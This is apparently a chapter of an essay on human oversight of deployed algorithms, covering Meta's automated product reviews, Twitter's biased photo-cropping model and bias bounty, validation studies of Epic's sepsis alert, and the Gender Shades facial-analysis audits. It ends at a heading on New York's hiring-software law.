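The case for automation is strongest for routine changes. If 50 teams a month want to store the same kind of data, they should all follow the same deletion rules, whichever reviewer they get. Software can apply such rules immediately and consistently. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that people can only do so much in a given time and that automation could reduce duplicated work. She added that the systems still needed human checks. Automating routine cases could also give reviewers more time for difficult ones, though this benefit would shrink if the company cut reviewers' jobs.

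The old system, which relied on human reviewers, also had flaws. One former employee, who opposed the change, said that outside scrutiny of Meta's new products regularly found problems the company should have taken more seriously.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, made the main opposing argument. He said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta does judge product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

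A questionnaire can miss risks that its questions don't cover. Suppose a team adds memory to a chatbot. The team truthfully answers questions about what the chatbot stores, for how long, and whether children can use it, and the review software returns sensible rules on consent and deletion. None of the questions cover whether lonely people might come to depend on a chatbot that remembers them. A human reviewer might not think of this either, but could ask a question that isn't on the form.

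Consistency also means that a mistake in a shared rule affects every project that relies on it. Automation speeds up what Argyris and Schön called single-loop correction, but someone still has to notice when the rules themselves no longer fit.

Meta's audits could do this, but rare mistakes are hard to find by sampling. Suppose Meta automates 900 reviews a year and 18 of them miss a serious new risk. If auditors check a random 45, they have about a 40% chance of picking none of the 18. If they pick one, they still have to recognise a risk that the questionnaire missed, which is unlikely if they only check that the software applied the rules correctly. Auditors would learn more by looking at what happened after launch and by sampling a larger share of projects that involve new technology or vulnerable users.

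Content moderation offers some indirect evidence. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting on posts that break its rules, and find 10% more actual violations. It also reports that employees described the shift to these systems as "a mess", with depleted teams and software that struggles with nuance, especially outside English. Both accounts could be true, since a system can do better on average while doing worse on unusual cases. Better average performance is therefore weak reassurance about automated product reviews, because unusual cases are the main reason to have a person review products.

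The Board has come close to examining these internal reviews at least once. Late in 2025, it recommended that moderators be able to see every image in a multi-image post before judging it, even when the system sends only one for review. It also asked Meta to make sure its moderation tools can handle a type of content whenever it introduces or significantly changes one. Meta said it would assess whether showing moderators every image was feasible, and that it already made sure its tools could handle new types of content. To check that second claim, the Board or the public would need to see Meta's pre-launch reviews.

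## Twitter's removal of automatic photo cropping

From 2018 to 2021 Twitter, now called X, used AI to choose which part of a photo to show in people's timelines. Users noticed that the crops seemed to show white faces more often than Black ones, and Twitter's own researchers later measured such a bias. They concluded that making the software fairer would not be enough, because the person posting a photo should decide how it looks. The case is old, but it is unusually well documented, and the reviewers asked whether the feature should exist.

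### How the software chose a crop

Twitter cropped photos to keep timelines consistent and let people see more tweets at a glance. At first, it centred each crop on the most prominent face it detected. When Twitter announced a replacement for this method in 2018, it explained that many photos contain no face and that the face detector often missed faces or found them where there were none.

The new system predicted "saliency", meaning how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. Researchers measure this with eye trackers and have found that people tend to look at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast. Twitter trained a neural network on eye-tracking data, then made it small and fast enough to process every photo on upload.

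*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how the software cropped photos. The software divided a photo into a grid, gave each point a saliency score and picked the highest-scoring point. It then trimmed either the width or the height to get the required shape, keeping that point inside the crop. If the scores on the left and right were nearly symmetrical, it cropped to the centre instead.

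This design assumed that where people look first is a good guide to what matters in a photo, and that software can find the best crop, or at least an acceptable one, for every photo without asking the person who posted it. The eye-tracking data came from a narrow group, since the subjects of such studies are often college students, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). Twitter applied the result to about 200 million daily users.

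### The complaints of September 2020

Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted an image on Twitter to show that the video-call software Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased him from the picture. The image included both men, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, as The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm* reported.

Other users began running tests. The programmer Tony Arcieri made tall images with Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell in different positions, and Twitter cropped out Obama every time. Swapping the colours of their ties made no difference, but inverting the colours of the whole picture did. However, *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?* (Höppner, 2020) described tests by the German broadcaster DW in which Twitter cropped out white people instead. It showed the Black footballer Jerome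 Boateng rather than his white teammate Bastian Schweinsteiger, and Will Smith rather than Tom Cruise. The viral examples showed that the software could crop out a Black person, but they didn't establish whether it did so more often than it cropped out a white person.

Twitter replied that it had tested for this before launch and found no racial or gender bias. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the test. Staff put two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the most salient point. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white with Black, white with Indian, white with Asian, and male with female. Twitter called its failure to publish the test an oversight and admitted that it should have anticipated the potential for harm when designing the feature.

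Two hundred trials were too few to reliably detect a moderate bias. Even with unbiased software, chance can easily move the result about 7 percentage points either side of 50%. Twitter's researchers later found that the software picked the white face 54% of the time. A test of 200 pairs would detect a bias of that size only about one time in five by the usual 95% standard, so the staff may have done the test properly and still missed the problem. If Twitter had published the method in 2018, an outside statistician could have pointed out that the sample was too small more than two years before the complaints.

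### What the 2021 study found

Two of the three researchers who repeated the test, Kyra Yee and Tao Tantipongpipat, belonged to Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) team, which was unrelated to the company Meta. The third, Shubhanshu Mishra, came from another research team.

The researchers used photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records gender and ethnic group. After filtering, they had 621 photos of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. They drew one photo at random from each of two groups, joined the photos side by side and recorded which one contained the most salient point. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. A system that favored neither group would pick each about 50% of the time.

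| Comparison | Group picked more often | Share of pairings |
|---|---|---:|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

The margin of error is about one percentage point, but this covers only random sampling within the collection. The researchers reused 213 photos of white women thousands of times, and celebrities' portraits may not resemble the pictures most people post.

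Even a split of 54 to 46 could matter, because the software always cropped a given photo the same way. A tiny difference in score could remove one person from the preview entirely, and everyone who saw a widely shared photo would see the same person missing. Yee and colleagues named this effect "argmax bias", after the mathematical operation of picking the highest value.

To look for a cause, the researchers scored each photo separately and then compared the highest scores. The preference for white women over Black women nearly disappeared, and among men the racial preference reversed. The preference for women over men remained. The software therefore seemed to be responding to the whole joined image, in which lighter skin stood out because most of the backgrounds were dark. This explanation fits an earlier test by a Twitter user, in which the software preferred Black faces on plain white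 backgrounds. The researchers called the explanation speculative and added that contrast would not excuse the result. They did not study whether the eye-tracking data had contributed.

### Crops of women's bodies

Some users had complained that the software cropped photos of women to their chests or legs. To test this, the researchers selected tall photos with more than one salient area, 100 of men and 100 of women. In each group, no more than three crops missed the head, and those centred on things like the number on a sports jersey. In May 2021, Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* reported no evidence of "objectification bias".

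*Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, reports a very different result for 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events. Twitter's software cropped 138 of the photos (41%) to the body, and the share ranged from 19% to 79% depending on the event. The women stood in front of walls covered in company logos, and the software often centred the crop on a logo or on something the woman was wearing.

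The two results are compatible. Both suggest that lettering and logos draw the crop away from the face, and a sample of ordinary celebrity photos contains few logo walls. The 41% figure does not describe Twitter as a whole, because Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane deliberately chose the kind of photo that had caused complaints. But red-carpet photos are common on social media, and the crop often failed on them, which could not be seen from Twitter's reassuring average.

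When the audit used faces in the same tall format as Arcieri's images, Twitter's software picked a white woman over a Black woman in 409 of 500 cases, or 82%, compared with 57% in Twitter's study. But Prabhu and colleagues also found that changing the shape, lighting or background of the images could radically alter the results, which would make it easy for someone to produce whatever figure they wanted.

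### Why equal rates would not settle the matter

Yee and colleagues argued that the more basic problem would have remained even if Twitter had adjusted the model to pick every group equally often. In a photo of one person with darker skin and one with lighter skin, for example, the meaning of choosing one of them for the preview depends on whether the post is about software engineers or criminals. The model can't take that into account, and neither can a test that counts how often each group appears.

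The same is true of the crops of women's bodies. Even if a jersey number alone caused the crop, people scrolling past don't know that and see a woman's body without her head. The researchers were worried about representational harm, which is harm from depictions that reinforce a group's lower standing. They thought the risk would remain as long as software determined how people appeared and users had no say.

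This was a reflexive review because the researchers rejected the belief that there was a best crop to predict. Microsoft used similar reasoning when it retired emotion inference a year later.

Automation did have advantages. Few people want to crop every photo by hand for several screen sizes, and a very long picture becomes unreadable if Twitter shrinks it to fit. The researchers compared several alternatives:

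- Choosing at random among the salient points would spread the attention around, but users could not predict the result.
- Offering users a few suggested crops would give them some control at the cost of extra work.
- Asking users to mark one point, around which software makes every crop, would give them full control over the focus, though many would find it a nuisance.
- Showing the whole photo would need no model at all.

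Twitter's researchers recommended further user studies before the company settled on a design, but thought that showing the whole photo was ideal where possible. I find their argument against automatic cropping convincing, partly because the person posting a photo knows what it is meant to show and can crop it themselves. A similar argument would be much weaker for something like spam filtering, which nobody could do by hand.

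### From promise to product change

On 1 October 2020, long before the study was finished, Twitter promised to rely less on automated cropping. It began testing uncropped photos with a small group of users in March 2021. According to Engadget's *Twitter is rolling out full-size image previews on mobile today* (2021), it released them to everyone on its iPhone and Android apps on 5 May. Twitter announced the study's results two weeks later.

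Gizmodo (2022) later wrote that Twitter had stopped using the algorithm after the ethics team found evidence of racial bias. The dates suggest that Twitter made the promise because of public complaints, and that the study then gave the company a better reason to keep it, though the researchers may have shared early results inside Twitter. Twitter adopted their broader conclusion, writing that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people".

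Twitter didn't stop cropping photos on its website until November 2021, and even then it kept cropping link previews and photos in tweets embedded on other sites, according to Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* (2021). Twitter said the March test had brought positive feedback but gave no figures. The lack of figures matters less than it would for a retrained model, which could have developed new biases, because showing the whole photo can't crop anyone out.

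### Paying outsiders to find more harms

Yee thought the study was decent but limited, particularly because it reduced race to Black and white. Rumman Chowdhury, the ethics team's director, wanted to go further by paying outsiders to find bias, just as security teams have long paid "bug bounties" to outsiders who find flaws in their software. Parag Agrawal, Twitter's chief technology officer, approved the plan, and his support helped the team get clearance from the legal and security departments in about four weeks.

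From 30 July to 6 August 2021, anyone could examine the cropping model and submit evidence of harm. Twitter received more than 30 entries and awarded five prizes, which ranged from $500 to $3,500. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes what the winners found:

| Prize | Finding |
|---|---|
| First | Making a face look younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned or more feminine tended to raise its saliency |
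| Second | The model rarely picked people with white hair in group photos; the entry also examined photos that included people with disabilities |
| Third | The model preferred English text to Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | The model preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | Adding simple padding around an image could prevent the crop |

The winning entry partly confirmed Twitter's own study, which had found preferences for white people and for women but had not tested for age, weight, disability or language. A member of the ethics team said at the awards ceremony that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year" (Kayser-Bril, *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*).

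The scoring itself favoured larger groups, because entries earned extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, told Tech Brew that this discouraged work on small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms. While judging, the organisers noticed that some important findings had scored too low to win, so they added honourable mentions for them.

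Kayser-Bril objected that Twitter had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures, and that the $7,000 in prizes came to about two weeks' pay for a software engineer. He argued that companies pay far more for reports of security flaws because customers and regulators give them reasons to, and that they faced no comparable pressure over bias. Twitter was already removing the feature, which made it easier to invite criticism but meant the findings could do little to change its cropping. The findings could still help other companies that used the same public eye-tracking data, and Twitter said it would use the scoring system in its own risk assessments of other models.

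### The loss of the review team

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. About a week later, the company laid off roughly half of its 7,500 staff, including several entire teams (Capelouto, 2022, *Elon Musk has laid off entire teams at Twitter, employees say*). Kristian Lum, a researcher on the ethics team, wrote that the whole team "minus one was let go". Twitter did not immediately answer when Gizmodo asked whether the team's work would continue.

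The team had expected this. According to Business Insider, former employees told Wired that they had hurried to publish several studies before the takeover. The studies preserved some of the team's knowledge for outsiders, but they were no substitute for reviewing future products.

The removal of automatic cropping could survive the dismissals because it needed no upkeep, but the new risk assessments and the regular bias bounties that Chowdhury hoped for needed people to run them. Twitter had concentrated much of its expertise in one team whose larger projects depended on executives' support, so new executives could end most of that work in a day. Microsoft's arrangement, with people responsible for this work in each product group as well as a central office, should be harder to dismantle, although an owner who cut half the staff could probably still do it.

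Companies have also cut responsible AI staff without a takeover. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, that Amazon's streaming service Twitch had laid off its ethical AI unit, and that Google had cut an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs.

It is much harder to say what Twitter's users lost. The dismissals are not evidence that its products became more harmful, and the people best equipped to measure that had gone. Even the team's earlier influence is uncertain. Mark Riedl, who studies AI at Georgia Tech, said in WIRED's *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter’s ‘Ethical AI’ Team* that its effect inside the company was "hard to discern from the outside". Cropping was an easy feature to give up, since many users disliked it and the replacement was simpler. In October 2021 the team had also published evidence that Twitter promoted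 right-leaning news sources more than left-leaning ones. Because that finding concerned how Twitter selects what people read, which is far more central to its business, it would have been a harder test of whether the team could get a product changed.

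## The Epic sepsis alert and hospital checks of purchased AI

Twitter built its cropping software and ran the service that used it, so it could study the fault and remove the feature itself. Hospitals buy much of their AI, often from the company that supplies their patient record system. The vendor can change the model, but the hospital has the evidence of how well it works.

One such product is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the US software company Epic Systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. About one in three people who die in US hospitals have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but staff often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. Every few minutes, Epic's model uses the patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score from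 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts staff.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that Epic developed the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it. The design assumption was that Epic's results would hold at each of them.

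### The test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption at Michigan Medicine, which was not one of the three health systems. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

The Michigan researchers first measured discrimination, meaning how well the model separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

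Staff experience the model as alerts, so two other measures matter more to them. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model catches, which was 33% at a threshold of 6. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which was 12%. The model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so it caught 843. Dividing each count by 38,455 gives the results per 1,000 stays:

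| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

(Some totals are off by one because of rounding.)

Staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, and they would have recognised many of those cases without the model. Only 183 of the sepsis patients the model flagged had not received antibiotics in time. That is about 5 per 1,000 hospital stays, or one for every 38 stays the model flagged.

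The false alarms occurred partly because sepsis is uncommon. The model wrongly flagged 17% of hospital stays without sepsis, and those stays were 14 times as common as stays with sepsis. Even if the model had caught every case at the same false-alarm rate, only 29% of its alerts would have been correct.

### Why Epic's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that the model predicted "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians", when hospitals most need help with the cases that clinicians miss. He did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

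The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2 p.m., the model raises the patient's score at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 4. This would count as predicting sepsis nearly two hours early, even though the doctor already suspected it before the score rose.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of its later scores.

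| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff also ordered related tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last measure, the model did no better than guessing. Part of the decline may be because hospitals have little data early in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. But in 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so late scores could easily make the model look useful. Some commentaries have since confused the AUC with sensitivity, reporting that the model "identified" high-risk patients 87% of the time.

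Accuracy also varied between hospitals. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several health conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model was therefore less accurate at hospitals with very sick patients, which had the most reason to want a warning.

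### Epic's reply and the redesign

Epic disputed the 2021 study, telling Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first. It said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

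The last point is Epic's best, because earlier treatment for even some of those patients could have saved lives. The argument about the threshold is weaker. Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine used 6 for its real alerts, as Kamran and colleagues reported. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases than the 67% already missed. It would not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

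Epic released a new version of its sepsis alert in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The study therefore may not have prompted the redesign, though it could still have influenced it.

In addition to a new threshold, Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and organ dysfunction. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. In effect, Epic dropped its assumption that one fixed model would suit every hospital. The company said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model, but experts published the definition in 2016, two years before Epic released the model.

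Hospitals moved to the new version gradually, whereas a ChatGPT update reaches every user at once. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Training the model locally takes work and a lot of data. Mass General Brigham, a large health system in the north-eastern US, used about 250,000 patient encounters, which a small hospital would take many years to collect.

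### Results for the new version

Three independent studies give a much better picture of the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined four health systems that had just started using the new version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Mass General Brigham, which had not yet decided whether to use it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version, without local training, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area.

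The table uses the Sepsis-3 definition and thresholds at which the model caught about 60% of cases.

| Study | Encounters | Local training | AUC | Correct alerts |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

This time Epic's own figures, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, held up fairly well elsewhere. The four-system study is the best evidence of improvement because the researchers ran both versions on the same patients. The original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version had a higher AUC at every site. The new version also depended less on clinicians' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before staff ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, however,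 it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when researchers excluded scores from after the first lactate order.

Local checks are still necessary. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or send its staff too many alerts.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if a complete blood count isn't available, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If we count them, the model caught about 42% of cases (60% of the remaining 70%). No model could have given much warning of sepsis that began so soon after arrival, but a hospital manager who read only the 60% figure would overestimate the share of cases the model catches.

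Most alerts are still false. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a useful balance might require 60% of alerts to be correct. At Mass General Brigham, the new version did not reach 50% at any threshold. A hospital might reasonably accept a much lower percentage for a dangerous condition if a nurse can rule it out in a minute, but not if each alert sets off a long series of tests.

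Tuttle and colleagues argue that even these figures are too favourable, because they are based only on the highest score from each stay or from the hours before sepsis. When the team instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of scores throughout each stay, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts so that staff are interrupted less. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts. But in the Tufts data, the same pause lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, correct one. The Tufts hospitals had not trained the model locally, so the AUC might fall less elsewhere. A hospital should test its muting rule along with the model, because the rule affects which alerts staff receive.

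### Why accuracy is hard to measure after launch

The outcome of a sepsis alert may take days to emerge, whereas a chatbot user can rate an answer within seconds. At Oregon Health & Science University, one of the four systems studied, a quarter of sepsis cases began more than three days after the patient arrived. An alert that looks false at first may therefore look like an early warning a few days later. Across the four systems, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case within 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 if any case later in the stay counted.

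Experts also disagree about which patients have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 encounters:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

One definition of sepsis can count more than twice as many cases as another, even with the same patients and scores. The AUC was highest under SEP-1, but alerts were most often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because it counts more cases. A vendor and a hospital could therefore reach different conclusions without either making a mistake, so they should agree on a definition before the test.

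The hardest problem is that an alert can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If staff treat them early and prevent 8 cases, the share of alerts followed by sepsis falls from 20% to 12%, and the model looks less accurate because its alerts led to effective treatment.

The error can also raise the measured share of correct alerts. Researchers usually identify Sepsis-3 cases by looking for organ dysfunction together with orders for cultures and antibiotics. Suppose the alerts lead staff to order both for 10 other patients whose organs are failing for a different reason. These patients now count as sepsis cases, and the share of correct alerts rises to 22%. The hospital sees almost the same figure as at the start and cannot tell from it that the alerts changed the outcomes of 18 patients.

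Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring, but the rate barely changes in the example either. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, recording scores that staff could not see, but couldn't because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

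The Mass General Brigham and Tufts researchers did use silent tests, which remove the problem. The best time for such a test is before launch, when nobody yet depends on the alerts. But because clinicians don't see the alerts during a silent test, it can't show whether patients would benefit.

To learn whether an alert improves care, a hospital needs to compare patients with and without it, ideally at random. In one randomised trial with 598 emergency patients, staff used a sepsis flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* describes a different alert, for septic shock, that was introduced across sites in random order. It had almost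 no effect, as 39.0% of patients received early treatment with the alert and 38.9% without it. The message to the pharmacist may explain the better result in the first trial, since an alert helps only if someone acts on it. At one major health system, staff acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

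None of the three 2026 studies measured whether the new version saves lives.

### Which hospitals check their models

A survey study published by Paige Nong and colleagues in 2025 found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% had tested them for bias, as Healthcare Dive reported. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to run such tests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. But hospitals that buy models need the tests more, because they know less about how the models work.

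The situation improved in 2024. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that the share of users checking all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, and for bias from 44% to 57%. Their figures for 2024 also show who was left behind:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | Evaluation after launch |
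|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |

**Independent hospitals were the least likely to check their AI, and the share that checked it for accuracy fell slightly, from 44% to 41%, while the share among hospitals in larger systems rose by ten points.** Limited money and staff are the obvious explanation, but small hospitals also have too few patients to measure accuracy precisely. The two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. With about 50 cases, a hospital that measured a sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and the margin would be wider within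 each age or racial group when checking for bias. Small hospitals would do better to pool their data or rely on tests at similar hospitals.

Bias checks matter even when overall accuracy is good. At Tufts, the same threshold caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The younger group had 54 cases, so the 35% figure is imprecise. The alert also wrongly flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. By contrast, Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those expected from different rates of sepsis.

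The survey figures probably overstate how closely hospitals check their models, because they are self-reported and only about half of hospitals responded. A hospital could also count a test on data from elsewhere in its health system as a check, although the nine-hospital study shows that accuracy can vary within a network. In 2024, 21% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had checked its models for bias, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. The survey also had no question about what hospitals did when a model failed.

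The need for checks is growing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI by 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. They did not ask how many hospitals tested these tools.

### Who can switch the alert off

Chang and colleagues found that two thirds of hospitals with predictive AI have a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it. About three quarters make more than one person or group accountable, and a quarter name four. Sharing accountability can bring in more expertise, but it can also leave nobody clearly in charge of stopping a model.

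Michigan Medicine is a useful example because its own researchers produced the critical evidence. Singh chaired its standing committee for overseeing machine learning, and its hospital operations committee chose the alert threshold. The public record does not show how often the oversight committee reviewed each model or whether it could switch one off.

Michigan Medicine was still using the original model for alerts when it moved to the new version in November 2024, more than three years after the 2021 study. Keeping the model may have been defensible, since it caught some patients whom staff had missed and the new version was not available until 2022. But Michigan Medicine has not published a decision that weighs those patients against the false alarms.

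Hospitals can turn the alert off without Epic's permission, and some did, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. A hospital committee could make that decision easier by setting a review date and a minimum standard before launch, such as one correct alert in every five. At Michigan, one in eight of the original model's alerts was correct, so the model would have failed that standard at its first review. The committee could still have kept it, but would have had to explain why.

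## Public audits and disclosure in facial analysis, hiring and AI models

Most people outside a company can't switch off its AI products the way a hospital can switch off a sepsis alert it finds unreliable, so they rely on publicity. They can test a product and publish the results, or press lawmakers to make companies publish more. This has worked better for facial analysis than for hiring software, partly because outsiders could test the facial analysis products themselves.

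### Naming companies in facial analysis

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++). Any customer could send photos to these products over the internet, so the auditors did not need the companies' help. They used portraits of members of parliament from Africa and Europe and compared error rates by gender and skin tone. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These results contradicted the design assumption that software with good average accuracy would work well for everyone.

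*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test with the same photos in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. All three companies in the first audit had released new versions of their products within seven months of it.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error | Error for darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft and Megvii | Yes | Fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points |
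| Amazon | No | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | No | 6.60% | 22.50% |

The three named companies had initial error rates of at most 34.7% for darker-skinned women, and each reduced its rate by at least 17.7 points. Their new error rates were therefore about 17% at most, well below those of Amazon and Kairos.

This suggests that naming companies publicly mattered. Anyone at Amazon or Kairos could have read Gender Shades and learned that such software often failed on darker-skinned women. If that information had been enough, their products should have improved too. A lack of money or skill is also unlikely to explain Amazon's result.

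But the first round didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so their products may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. For example, if Kairos had been wrong about 45% of darker-skinned women a year earlier, it would have improved as much as the named companies. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii may also have been working on new versions before the audit. Their largest gains were for darker-skinned women, the group Gender Shades had drawn attention to, but this group also had the most room for improvement.

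The new versions might do less well on other photos, since the companies knew which benchmark the auditors had used. With only five companies, none chosen at random, one or two unusual cases could account for much of the difference. Naming companies probably helped, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

The re-audit is still unusually good evidence because Buolamwini and Raji used the same test as before to check the results of the companies' changes. They measured how accurately the software guessed gender, a narrower question than whether anyone should sell such guesses. Microsoft didn't stop offering gender guesses in Azure Face until 2022.

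### New York's law on hiring software

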